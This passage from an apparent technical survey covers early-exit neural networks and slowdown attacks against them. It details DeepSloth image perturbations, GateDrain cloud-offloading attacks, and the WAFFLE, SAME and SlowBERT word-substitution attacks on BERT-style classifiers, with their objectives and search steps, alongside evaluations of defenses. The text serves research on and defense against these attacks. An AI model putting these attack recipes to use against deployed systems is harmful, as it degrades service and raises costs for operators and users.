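Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's ten-point gain is clearly larger than chance variation. Halawi and colleagues report that a middle layer also beat the final one in each of the other models, including Llama 2 7B, where layer 19 did better on all 14 datasets.

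The cause is better established in language models than in image classifiers. When Halawi and colleagues removed only the late attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) from GPT-J, accuracy with wrong labels rose to 47.6%, almost as much as when they removed the late layers entirely. Removing only the late feed-forward parts raised it to 38.0%. They also identified five heads that pick up the labels of earlier examples from the same class and make those labels more likely in the output. Removing these five heads shrank the accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels by 39% on average, while removing five random heads barely reduced it.

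One objection is that if every positive review in the prompt is labelled "negative", the user might want the labels reversed, which would make the model's final answer right. Halawi and colleagues tested part of this by replacing the labels "positive" and "negative" on film reviews with "A" and "B". The middle layers then did no better than chance, so with the real labels they must have relied on what the words mean. This explains the early answer, but the correct answer still depends on what the user wanted.

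The experiment also stopped processing every input at the same layer, so it did not test whether a rule could find the right layer for each prompt. It is still good evidence that middle layers can hold a better answer than the final layer.

### Early exit as protection against bad context

In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues use a model that exits when a layer's confidence reaches a threshold. If no layer reaches it, the model ignores the examples or documents in the prompt and answers the question without them, using all its layers.

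To choose the threshold, they compare this procedure with the full model answering without any context:

loss = error with context and early exit − error without context

When answers are either right or wrong, the loss is 1 if the context made a correct answer wrong, −1 if it made a wrong answer correct, and 0 otherwise. Learn then Test, a statistical procedure, uses calibration prompts to choose a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the average loss on new prompts below a chosen limit.

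Learn then Test accepts only losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work therefore set negative losses to zero, which ignores the benefit of helpful context. Wynn and colleagues instead add 1 to both the loss and the limit, then divide each by 2. Suppose that context makes 8 out of 100 answers wrong and corrects 10. The average loss is −0.02, which is below a limit of 0.05. Setting negative losses to zero would raise the average to 0.08, and the procedure would reject the threshold.

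In the same example, the 8 spoiled answers remain spoiled, and the 10 repaired ones only outweigh them in the average. The guarantee also holds only if new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, so it does not cover an attacker who writes a different kind of misleading context.

In tests of five models on nine tasks, the average loss stayed within the limit. At a limit of 0.05, the method ran 53% fewer layers on average than the version that sets negative losses to zero, and up to 81.8% fewer on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages. These figures compare two early-exit methods, so they don't measure the saving over a full model.

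The model rarely fell back to answering the question without the passage. On SQuAD 2.0, it did so for 3.0% of questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with helpful ones. When it ignored a misleading passage, its answer without the passage was better 71% of the time. For the remaining 97% of questions with misleading passages, the only protection was stopping at a good layer.

### When later tokens need the skipped layers

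An image classifier can stop processing an image once it exits early, but a language model still has to generate the rest of the text. Attention in each layer uses vectors called keys and values, which the model computes for earlier tokens at that layer and stores in a cache. If one token exits at layer 10 and the next continues to layer 20, the cache has no entries for the first token in layers 11 to 20. Computing the missing entries reduces the savings from exiting early, and estimating them may introduce errors.

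Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) copied the exit layer's hidden state into all the skipped layers in their method, *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM). Each skipped layer then computed its own keys and values from the copy. They tested this on news summaries using a version of T5 with eight layers for generating text. To isolate the effect of copying, they used an ideal exit that stops at the first layer whose top token matches the last layer's. The summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, against 38.32 for the full model. When the skipped layers reused the exit layer's keys and values instead of computing their own, the score fell to 23.02.

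The ideal exit used only 1.53 of the eight layers per token. CALM's best practical rule, which stops when the gap between the two highest probabilities is large enough, used between 1.73 and 5.73, depending on how much the summaries were allowed to differ in wording or quality. When little difference was allowed, intermediate layers therefore had the final token long before the rule could safely stop. The ideal exit is chosen to match the full model's token, whether or not that token is correct, so it can measure wasteful but not destructive overthinking.

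The rule also requires a lot of computation because it scores the whole vocabulary after each layer. On the summaries, the layers that generate text performed about twice as many FLOPs per token as without exits. CALM was still an estimated 1.4 to 3.5 times faster, because the next layer can start while the rule is using the previous layer's output to score the vocabulary.

Mistakes also spread, because each token depends on the ones before it. Schuster and colleagues found that a changed token did more damage near the start of a text than near the end, so they made the threshold strict at first and relaxed it as the text grew.

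LayerSkip checks early tokens before accepting them. Elhoushi and colleagues trained Llama models while randomly skipping layers, dropping later ones more often, and trained a single output step to predict tokens from any layer's output. During generation, the first layers draft several tokens, and the remaining layers check the whole group in one pass and correct it where necessary. This made the models 1.34 to 2.16 times faster, depending on the task.

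The technique is a form of speculative decoding, in which a quick draft precedes a full check. It saves time because checking several tokens together is faster than producing them one by one. But every token in the final text still goes through all the layers, and the model uses the last layer's choice when it differs from the draft. If the early layers were right and the last layer is wrong, the check replaces the right token with the wrong one.

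### Why batches remove the saving

Services usually process many requests together, because much of the time goes into reading the model's weights from memory. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports that a step of Llama 2 70B took 25.4 milliseconds for 16 requests and 28.1 milliseconds for 47. If even one request needs the deep layers, the computer must read those layers' weights anyway, so the other requests save little time by exiting early. If each token has an independent 90% chance of exiting, all the tokens in a batch of 16 exit 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶), and all those in a batch of 64 exit about 0.1% of the time.

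Forcing the whole batch to act together doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues tested several rules on school mathematics problems with a 13-billion-parameter LayerSkip model, a possible exit after layer 15 of 40, and batches of 64:

| Rule | Tokens that exit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No early exits | 0% | 26.4% |
| Each request processed alone | 50.7% | 21.6% |
| Batch exits if all tokens qualify | 0.5% | 25.2% |
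| Batch exits if most tokens qualify | 83.5% | 3.2% |
| DREX | 53% | 20.8% |

DREX lets each token follow its own exit decision. Tokens that need the deep layers wait, and every few steps the model runs all of them through those layers in one pass. Meanwhile, a request with a waiting token either pauses or continues from a provisional token that the deep layers check later. The table shows that DREX removes most of the damage from batching, but not the loss of about five points caused by the exits themselves.

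In a simulation where 90% of tokens exited after a quarter of the layers, DREX made Llama 2 70B about 2.2 times faster. A single request would speed up more, by a factor of 1 / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1), or about 3.1. Liu and colleagues say current early-exit models reach such exit rates only with a large loss of quality. With real LayerSkip exits on news summaries, DREX was 1.58 to 1.91 times faster, and quality fell by at most 1.4 points on a measure similar to ROUGE-L.

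### How much recent models could save

Large reported savings often leave out the overhead of early exit. *River-LLM* (2026) reports a theoretical speedup of 3.3 times for Llama 3.2 1B with a 6% drop in accuracy, assuming that exit decisions and handling missing cache entries take no time. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) acknowledges that its measured gains depend on an ideal exit and exclude the time to fill the cache for skipped layers.

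Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, found that even an ideal exit rule would save little computation. Their rule compares each layer's scores for the whole vocabulary with the last layer's scores, which a real rule wouldn't have, and exits at the first layer where the two are similar enough. They set the required similarity to skip as many layers as possible while losing no more than about five points of accuracy. They tested the rule on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, the same school mathematics problems as above.

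| Model | Year | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2024 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models offer less room for early exits, probably because better training leaves fewer redundant layers. But the trend is uneven, because GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models in the table, could skip the most. Each test used only 100 prompts, so a five-point loss amounts to five answers.

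They call these figures an upper bound, but the bound applies only to exits based on this kind of similarity. A layer can have the same top token as the final layer while its scores for thousands of other tokens still differ. An ideal exit that compared only the top token, like the one in CALM, might skip more layers without changing the text.

None of the models in the table were trained for early exits. After LayerSkip training, Llama 3 8B rose from 0.46 to 0.54 on a score that combines the share of layers skipped with similarity to the last layer. Larger models also tended to score higher. The study covers only models with public weights, so the largest commercial systems may differ.

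There is less evidence about deployed systems. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) describes vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and lists speculative decoding among its features but not early exit. The list may be incomplete and covers only one program, so it is weak evidence of what commercial services do. If a service runs every layer for every token, an attacker has no early exits to disable. The amount of computation an answer requires still depends on how many tokens the model generates, which matters most for models that produce long chains of reasoning.

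## DeepSloth: image changes that keep a network from exiting early

In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) tested how completely an attacker can disable the exits of image classifiers that have internal classifiers. Their attack, DeepSloth, makes a small change to a photograph so that no internal classifier is confident enough for the network to stop. The team included Kaya and Dumitras, who had measured overthinking a year earlier. The team attacked MSDNet and three networks from that earlier study (VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet).

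This time the three older networks, VGG-16, MobileNet and ResNet-56, had an internal classifier after every block of layers. VGG-16 and MobileNet had 14 exits each, ResNet-56 had 27, and MSDNet had six. The three older networks stopped when a classifier's confidence was high enough, and MSDNet stopped when the entropy of its prediction was low enough. Hong and colleagues set these thresholds on held-out images so that each network stopped as early as possible while losing at most 5% of its best accuracy. They repeated the main tests with a looser limit of 15%. The figures below use the 5% limit unless marked otherwise.

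The attacker can alter an image before it reaches the network, for example by taking over the camera that supplies it. Each color value may change by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the usual 256 levels, which a person is unlikely to notice. In the main tests, the attacker knows the network's weights and training data (a white-box attack).

### Efficacy and how to calculate it

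To compare networks with different exits, Hong and colleagues use a measure of how early inputs exit, called efficacy. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of images that have already exited against the share of the full network's computation used so far.

Take the invented cat network again, with exits that cost 0.3, 0.6 and 1 and release 60%, 25% and 15% of the pictures. No picture has left before 0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.6 the share that has left is 60%, and between 0.6 and 1 it is 85%. The area is

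0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.52

This network used 48% of the full computation on average, so its efficacy of 0.52 equals the share of computation it saves. If an attacker keeps every picture in the network until the last exit, the curve stays at 0 until the end and the efficacy is 0.

The published values are estimates from the trapezoidal rule, which joins the points of the curve with straight lines instead of steps. For the cat network this gives 0.68, which is too high because a sloping line counts some pictures as having left before they reach an exit. The error shrinks as the exits get closer together. With 14 exits, efficacy is still roughly the share of computation saved.

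### Why attacks that cause errors do not cause delays

Attackers who want a network to give wrong answers often use projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves every color value a small step in the direction that increases the network's error, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Hong and colleagues first checked whether attacks of this kind also slow down a multi-exit network. Each cell in the table gives efficacy and then accuracy on CIFAR-10.

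| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-56 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77, 89% | 0.52, 87% | 0.83, 87% |
| PGD on the final classifier | 0.79, 29% | 0.55, 12% | 0.85, 14% |
| PGD on the average of all exits | 0.85, 10% | 0.82, 1% | 0.93, 3% |
| One change reused on every image | 0.71, 68% | 0.55, 44% | 0.77, 60% |

Accuracy collapsed, but in most cases the images exited the network earlier than before. The clearest case is ResNet-56 under the averaged attack, where efficacy rose from 0.52 to 0.82 while only 1% of the answers were right. The reused change lowered efficacy on VGG-16 and MobileNet, but only by 0.06.

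These attacks produce confident errors. Suppose an attacker changes the easy cat picture so that exit 1 gives "dog" a probability of 0.95. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the network stops there, as it did when "cat" had 0.95, because the exit rule depends only on how high the top probability is. An attack on the final classifier alone also fails to cause delays, because it leaves the output of the early layers mostly intact, so the network still classifies an easy picture at an early exit.

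Hong and colleagues illustrate this with maps of the numbers that VGG-16 computes for pictures of dogs. In an early block, DeepSloth moved the pictures slightly further from their original positions than PGD did. In a middle block, PGD moved them much further than DeepSloth did, which fits with PGD causing confident misclassification. The maps compress many dimensions into two and cover a single class, so they are weak evidence for the explanation.

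### A uniform target at every exit

DeepSloth keeps the step-by-step method of PGD and changes its goal. The target is a uniform output, in which each of the m classes has a probability of 1/m. Let x be the image, v the change to it, Fᵢ(x + v) the probabilities at exit i, u the uniform output and K the number of exits. The attacker looks for the v that minimizes

total loss = L(F₁(x + v), u) + L(F₂(x + v), u) + … + L(F_K₋₁(x + v), u)

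L is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a uniform target it is

L(p, u) = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ) / m

In the cat network, the easy picture's probabilities at exit 1 (0.95, 0.03 and 0.02) give a loss of 2.49. The hard picture's probabilities (0.40, 0.45 and 0.15) give 1.20. The lowest possible loss is 1.10, which occurs when each class has a third of the probability. Lowering the loss therefore makes the internal classifier's output for an easy picture more like its output for a hard one.

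Each step updates the change as follows:

new v = clip(v − α × sign of the gradient)

The gradient measures how the total loss changes with each color value, and the attacker uses its sign to decide whether to raise or lower that value. The step size α is 0.002, and "clip" trims every value of v to the range from −0.03 to 0.03. The paper prints a plus sign before α, but lowering the loss requires a step against the gradient. The attack takes 30 steps, which is more than enough for a color value to reach the limit.

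The same target works against both exit rules because a uniform output has the lowest possible confidence and the highest possible entropy. On CIFAR-10, these values are 0.10 and 2.30. The attacker only needs to push confidence below the threshold at each exit, or entropy above it, so the output doesn't have to be fully uniform. The objective doesn't contain the thresholds, so the attacker can use it without knowing them.

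Hong and colleagues did not test a patience rule. Nearly uniform outputs may not stop a network that uses one from exiting early, because "cat" could be slightly ahead at every exit and the classifiers would still agree. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes SAME, an attack on text classifiers that adds a separate term to its objective to break this agreement.

### Efficacy and accuracy under attack

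DeepSloth removed nearly all early exits from all four networks:

| Dataset | Network | Efficacy before | Efficacy after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSDNet | 0.89 | 0.06 | 85% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 88% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 0.83 | 0.01 | 87% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 87% | 19% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MSDNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 55% | 7% |
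| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 57% | 2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNet | 0.42 | 0.02 | 57% | 6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-56 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 51% | 7% |

If efficacy is roughly the share of computation saved, the average computation VGG-16 used per image rose about fourfold on CIFAR-10, from 0.23 of the full network's to 0.99. On Tiny ImageNet it rose only about 1.6 times, from 0.61 to 1, because fewer images had been exiting early and so there were smaller savings to lose.

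Looser thresholds gave almost no protection. At the 15% limit, VGG-16 had an efficacy of 0.89 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.04 on attacked ones. MSDNet's efficacy on attacked images was 0.06 for both datasets at both limits. Part of this remaining efficacy may come from the trapezoidal rule, because with only six exits, the straight line up to the last one adds some area even if no image exits early.

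The type of limit on the attacker matters more. DeepSloth normally limits the change to each color value separately. Hong and colleagues also tried limiting the overall change, measured either as the sum of all the individual changes or as the square root of the sum of their squares. VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 then kept an efficacy of 0.12 under the first limit and 0.22 under the second, while MSDNet kept 0.36 and 0.52. Hong and colleagues suggest that these versions of the attack are harder to optimize, so a better search might do more damage within the same limits.

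The drop in accuracy was a side effect. The sum in the objective leaves out the final classifier, but that classifier depends on the same layers as the earlier exits, and on CIFAR-10 its answers were little better than guesses. An operator who checked the answers would soon notice. The drop in accuracy also complicates the claim by Hong and colleagues that DeepSloth makes the networks overthink on almost all images. A network overthinks only if an earlier layer could already have given the correct answer, and the tests do not show how often that was true of the attacked images.

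### Slow answers that are still correct

An attacker may want to raise the operator's costs without giving users reason to complain. For this case, Hong and colleagues replaced the uniform target with one that slightly favors the true class. For the cat picture, the target might be 0.36 for "cat" and 0.32 for each of the others. "Cat" remains the top prediction at every exit, but its probability is far below any useful threshold.

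On VGG-16 and CIFAR-10, this version lowered accuracy from 88% to 81% and efficacy from 0.77 to 0.02, eliminating nearly all of the computational savings from exiting early. The version that favored a wrong class lowered accuracy to 4% and efficacy to 0.01. Both versions took 75 smaller steps instead of 30.

The version that preserves accuracy is the clearest example of an attacker causing wasteful overthinking. It is also the more serious one for an operator, who would notice little by checking the quality of the answers. Hong and colleagues tested it on one network and one dataset. The attacker must know the true class of each image, but could usually find it by looking at the picture or running the clean image through a good classifier.

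### Reusing one change on many images

Making a separate change for each image takes a lot of computation, because every step requires a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to calculate the gradient. The attacker therefore does more computation than the attack adds to the victim's. On a data-center graphics processor, DeepSloth took 44 seconds to process the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about as long as PGD.

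With a universal perturbation, the attacker doesn't have to calculate a separate change for each image. The attacker calculates one change from a few hundred training images and adds it to every later image. On CIFAR-10, this calculation used 250 images and took about two seconds. A class-universal perturbation is one change for all images of a single class, such as trucks. The table gives efficacy, averaged over ten classes in the class-universal column.

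| Dataset | Network | No attack | Universal | Class-universal | Separate change per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSDNet | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Tiny ImageNet | MSDNet | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNet | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

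Random noise lowered efficacy by about 3% at most. Universal perturbations lowered it more but left most early exits in use, and MSDNet lost less than a tenth of its efficacy on either dataset. The attack also lowered accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 88% to 65% under the universal version and to 35% under the class-universal one.

Applying the same change to every image probably works poorly because images of different classes need different changes to make the network uncertain. This universal perturbation pushed images towards a few classes. For example, the share of CIFAR-10 images that the network labeled as birds rose from about 10% to 17%. Hong and colleagues therefore tried one change per class, which worked better but requires the attacker to know each image's class in advance.

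The Daily Swig's *DoS-style attacks can slow deep neural networks to a crawl* wrongly reports that DeepSloth cuts efficacy by 5–45% even when the attacker lacks exact information about the network. In the paper's introduction, that range describes reusable perturbations, which the attacker calculated with full access to the network. The paper's tables give relative losses in efficacy of about 2–21% for universal perturbations and 8–50% for class-universal ones, across these three networks and both threshold settings.

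### Attacking a network the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker without access to the victim's weights can build a substitute network, calculate the image changes on it and hope that they also work on the victim. Hong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in four ways. They gave the attacker the wrong architecture, only part of the training data, data from a different task, or a substitute that saves computation by a different mechanism. The table covers the tests in which the victim was a multi-exit network.

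| Substitute network | Victim | Efficacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | VGG-16 | 0.77 → 0.63 | 88% → 78% |
| VGG-16 | MSDNet | 0.89 → 0.87 | 85% → 73% |
| VGG-16, 10% of the training data | VGG-16 | 0.77 → 0.66 | 88% → 81% |
| VGG-16, 25% of the training data | VGG-16 | 0.77 → 0.50 | 88% → 73% |
| VGG-16, 50% of the training data | VGG-16 | 0.77 → 0.45 | 88% → 72% |
| VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.77 → 0.63 | 88% → 83% |

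Even the best of these attacks left the victim with more than half of its efficacy, whereas white-box attacks left it with almost none. Knowing the architecture and a quarter of the training data helped the attacker more than knowing all the training data but not the architecture. Changes made on MSDNet slowed VGG-16, but those made on VGG-16 barely slowed MSDNet. Hong and colleagues take this as a hint that efficient multi-exit networks make better substitutes, though the evidence comes from only one pair of networks.

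The DeepSloth paper also calls the substitute trained on CIFAR-100 particularly dangerous, since an attacker can collect similar pictures without seeing the victim's data. It did slightly better than a substitute trained on 10% of the right data (0.63 against 0.66, where lower is better for the attacker), but clearly worse than one trained on 25%. CIFAR-100 also closely resembles CIFAR-10, with photographs of the same size and similar subjects, so the test gives little evidence about tasks that are less alike.

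The victim in the fourth test was SkipNet, a network with no internal classifiers that decides at each block whether to skip it. On clean images, it saved about 50% of the computation with about 94% accuracy. On images changed to slow MSDNet, the saving fell to about 32% and the accuracy to 37%. This suggests that exiting early and skipping blocks share a weakness, but the test did not include an ordinary attack for comparison. Images that SkipNet mostly misclassifies might make it run more blocks even if they were not designed to cause delays.

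Later attacks require less knowledge of the target model. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists SPLAT, a stealthy black-box attack on multi-exit models. It also describes refined energy attacks that lower confidence and still work when the attacker knows only part of the model. With such attacks, more people could slow a network down, but the maximum slowdown does not increase because a multi-exit network cannot run more layers than it has.

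### Forcing a device to use the cloud

A small device can run the first part of a multi-exit network and leave the rest to a server. If the first exit's prediction is confident enough, the device answers immediately. Otherwise, it sends its data to the server and waits. Hong and colleagues split MSDNet at its first exit and estimated 11 milliseconds for the round trip to a nearby server.

Average latency here is the share of images the device sends, multiplied by 11 milliseconds. It excludes computation time in both parts of the network.

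| Dataset | Sent to the cloud, clean | Sent to the cloud, attacked | Latency, clean | Latency, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96% | 0.5 ms | about 11 ms |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67% | 99.97% | 7.4 ms | about 11 ms |

The attack removes the benefit of splitting the network, since the device waits about as long as it would if it sent every image. On CIFAR-10, though, 4% of the attacked images still left at the first exit, so Dumitras slightly overstated the result when he told The Daily Swig that the team could craft a change that wipes out the savings for any input.

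The abstract gives the latency increase in this experiment as 1.5 to 5 times. As Gu and colleagues point out in their survey, this figure compares the added latency with the time the attacker spends on each image, about 2 milliseconds on a graphics processor, though the abstract's wording suggests a comparison with normal latency. On CIFAR-10 the attack adds about 10.5 milliseconds, roughly five times the attacker's time. On Tiny ImageNet it adds 3.6 milliseconds, which is 1.8 times the attacker's time by the rounded figures. Compared with normal latency, the increase is about 20 times on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times on Tiny ImageNet.

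The attacker's ratio is meant to show that the attack is worth the effort, but it compares the attacker's time on a powerful processor with the time the victim spends mostly waiting for a network connection. The ratio also depends on the distance to the server, and a slower connection would make the attack look better without any change to the images.

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same weakness exists when the device and the cloud run separate networks. It attacks EdgeBoost, which pairs a small classifier on the device with a large one in the cloud. The device sends an image to the cloud if the gap between its two highest probabilities is below a threshold. The attacker narrows the gap until it is just below that threshold and then stops, so the output does not have to become uniform. With a pixel limit almost the same as DeepSloth's, the attack raised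 the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

Accuracy held up much better than under DeepSloth. On the attacked images, the cloud network was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 90.6% on the clean versions. The difference from DeepSloth is probably that the cloud network shares no layers with the device's classifier, so a change that confuses one need not confuse the other. (The extra load also slows the service for other users when the cloud is near capacity.)

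EdgeBoost's confidence was also well calibrated, since calibration had reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 14.8% to 2.3% on ordinary images. This gave no protection, because calibration describes how confidence behaves on typical images, and the attacker chooses atypical ones.

Gu and colleagues also designed an attack on EdgeBoost for an attacker who can see only whether an image went to the cloud. The attacker tries random patterns that raise or lower every color value by the maximum allowed amount, stopping at the first one that works or after 30 attempts. The response time could reveal where the image went, since the device's network takes 1.3 milliseconds and the cloud's takes 27.4. But Gu and colleagues assumed in their tests that the attacker could see this reliably. Nobody measured the response time over a real connection, where other delays might hide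 the difference.

### Adversarial training recovers part of the saving

The standard defense against altered images is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Hong and colleagues first trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 images altered with PGD, then added internal classifiers and trained those on images from various attacks. Each row of the table names the attack used to train the internal classifiers, and each cell gives efficacy and accuracy.

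| Training of the exits | Clean images | PGD on the average of all exits | DeepSloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0.77, 89% | 0.85, 10% | 0.01, 13% |
| PGD | 0.61, 72% | 0.64, 23% | 0.33, 70% |
| PGD on the average of all exits | 0.53, 72% | 0.47, 35% | 0.32, 70% |
| DeepSloth | 0.74, 72% | 0.82, 14% | 0.44, 67% |
| DeepSloth and PGD | 0.61, 73% | 0.63, 23% | 0.33, 70% |

Adversarial training restored accuracy far better than speed. Under DeepSloth, the defended networks classified 67–70% of images correctly, close to their accuracy on clean images. Their efficacy recovered to 0.32–0.44, well below the undefended network's 0.77 on clean images.

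The defense also lowered every defended network's accuracy on clean images by 16 or 17 points. Networks with exits trained on PGD images also exited later on clean images, with an efficacy of 0.53 to 0.61. One likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network less confident in general, so fewer images reach the threshold for exiting. An operator using such a network would give up some of the computational savings on ordinary images to keep some under attack.

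Training the exits on DeepSloth images alone gave the best efficacy on both clean and attacked images. But the averaged PGD attack then reduced accuracy to 14%, compared with 35% for exits trained on that attack. The two networks had similar accuracy under ordinary PGD on the final classifier, at 38% and 36%, so the lost resistance was to attacks aimed at the exits. Training on both kinds of images restored some of that resistance but lost the gain in efficacy.

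### Cleaning the image or watching the exits

An alternative is to process each image before it reaches the network, to try to erase the attacker's change. DefQ, a defense for multi-exit models, uses quantization, which rounds numbers to a small set of allowed values. Rounding also makes the gradient hard for an attacker to use, because a tiny change to a value usually has no effect but occasionally has a large one. DefQ's designers conjecture that the defense would hold against an attacker who knows about it.

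The GateDrain experiments give a reason to doubt that. Gu and colleagues tested twelve image-processing defenses that require no retraining, but attackers who adapted to the defenses defeated them. If a defense made the gradient useless, the attacker replaced it with a smooth approximation, and if a defense was random, the attacker averaged over many random versions. These tests concern the decision to send an image to the cloud, so they are better evidence about the reasoning behind DefQ than about how well it protects a multi-exit network.

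Hong and colleagues suggested leaving the network as it is and flagging users whose images continue past the early exits unusually often, but they did not test this. An attack with a separate change for each image should be easy to spot, since it cuts the share of CIFAR-10 images that leave MSDNet at the first exit from 95% to 4%. A universal perturbation that lowers MSDNet's efficacy from 0.89 to 0.85 would be much harder to detect, because a user with more difficult pictures could cause a similar drop.

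## WAFFLE and SAME: rewording text to slow a classifier

DeepSloth slightly shifts every color value in a photograph, but a word can't be changed by a small amount. The attacker has to replace it, misspell it or leave it alone, and the gradient mostly points towards combinations of numbers that don't correspond to any word. People also notice an odd word more easily than a faint change of color.

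In 2023, several teams slowed multi-exit versions of BERT and its relatives. Coalson, Ritter and colleagues introduced an attack called WAFFLE in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, and Chen, Chen and colleagues introduced one called SAME in *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*. Both teams used tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English sentence tests, and attacked DeeBERT, which exits when its prediction has low entropy, and PABEE, the patience-based network of Zhou and colleagues. Coalson and colleagues also attacked PastFuture, which combines the predictions of the exits a text has already passed with estimates of what the later exits will predict.

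### Choosing which words to replace

Like DeepSloth, WAFFLE pushes each internal classifier towards a uniform output. DeepSloth's loss has no upper limit, however, and a word search that uses it keeps changing words until the text no longer resembles the original. Coalson and colleagues therefore designed a score between 0 and 1. Internal classifier i, with probabilities pᵢ over N classes, contributes

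sᵢ = 1 − D(pᵢ, u) / (N − 1)

where u is the uniform output and D adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities, ignoring their signs. For a film review, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give D = 0.90 and a score of 0.10. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 give D = 0.20 and a score of 0.80. The printed formula adds up the scores of all the classifiers, which would exceed 1, so the stated range implies an average.

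Coalson and colleagues adapted the search itself from the text attack TextFooler:

1. Remove each word in turn and rank the words by how much their removal raises the score, ignoring common ones such as "the".
2. Take the highest-ranked word and collect its closest synonyms with the same part of speech.
3. Try each synonym in the text, and discard it if a separate model that compares sentence meanings finds the result too different.
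4. If any remaining version reaches a target score, return the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise keep the highest-scoring version and move on to the next word.

WAFFLE does not limit how many words it changes. The similarity check in step 3 compares each version with the text just before the latest replacement, so small shifts in meaning can add up. The attack changed "Mount Olympus towers up from the center of the earth" to "Install Olympus towers up from the facilities of the planet" in one example.

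Changing a single word is sometimes enough to prevent an early exit. The sentence "He can not have been working" comes from CoLA, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence is grammatical. When WAFFLE replaced "He" with "Her", the sentence passed all 11 internal classifiers without exiting, and the final layer's answer was counted as an error. That answer may be correct, because the new sentence is ungrammatical, but the change still delayed the output.

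### Making neighbouring classifiers disagree

A uniform target may not defeat a patience rule, because the classifiers can still agree on a label. SAME therefore adds an objective that gives each classifier a different target label from the previous classifier's. The target is the classifier's top label, unless that matches the previous target, in which case it is the second-ranked label.

Suppose every classifier labels a review "positive". The targets are then "negative" for the first classifier, "positive" for the second, "negative" for the third, and so on. If the attacker makes the classifiers output these labels, no two consecutive classifiers agree and the patience counter never rises.

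Chen and colleagues combine the two objectives at each layer and weight the layers by where the text currently exits. Layers before the exit get a constant weight. The exit layer gets a weight of 1, and each later layer gets β times the weight of the one before it. If β were 2 and the text exited at layer 5, layer 6 would get a weight of 2 and layer 7 a weight of 4. This concentrates the search on layers the text has not yet reached, where it could still exit. When an edit delays the exit, the weights shift to match the new exit layer.

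SAME can change at most 10% of the words. It uses the gradient to find the most influential words, then generates 100 candidate edits, which are either typing errors (SAME-Char) or whole replacement words (SAME-Word). It keeps the five candidates with the latest exits for the next round. The replacement words need not be synonyms, but the attacked reviews scored fairly close to the originals on a measure of similarity in meaning. They averaged 0.89 for replaced words and 0.96 for typing errors, where 1 is identical.

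The disagreement objective caused most of PABEE's slowdown on film reviews. Used alone, it cut the network's speed from 1.98 to 1.15 times that of the full model, and the complete attack cut it to 1.08 times.

*SlowBERT* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested the uniform target against patience-based early exit. The BERT model classified whether two news sentences were paraphrases, and it exited once four consecutive classifiers agreed. Normal texts exited after 4.05 layers on average, and texts edited towards a uniform output exited after 4.04. The paper's own attack delayed the exit to 7.10 layers by choosing the edit that delayed it most and using closeness to a uniform output only to break ties.

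WAFFLE uses only the uniform target, yet it slowed PABEE a great deal. The patience setting may explain the difference, because Coalson and colleagues required seven classifiers to agree, and a single disagreement resets the count. When outputs are nearly uniform, a disagreement is more likely in a run of seven classifiers than in a run of four. Zhang and colleagues' results on film reviews fit this explanation, since the uniform target delayed the exit by 1.1 layers when four classifiers had to agree and by 2.1 when eight did.

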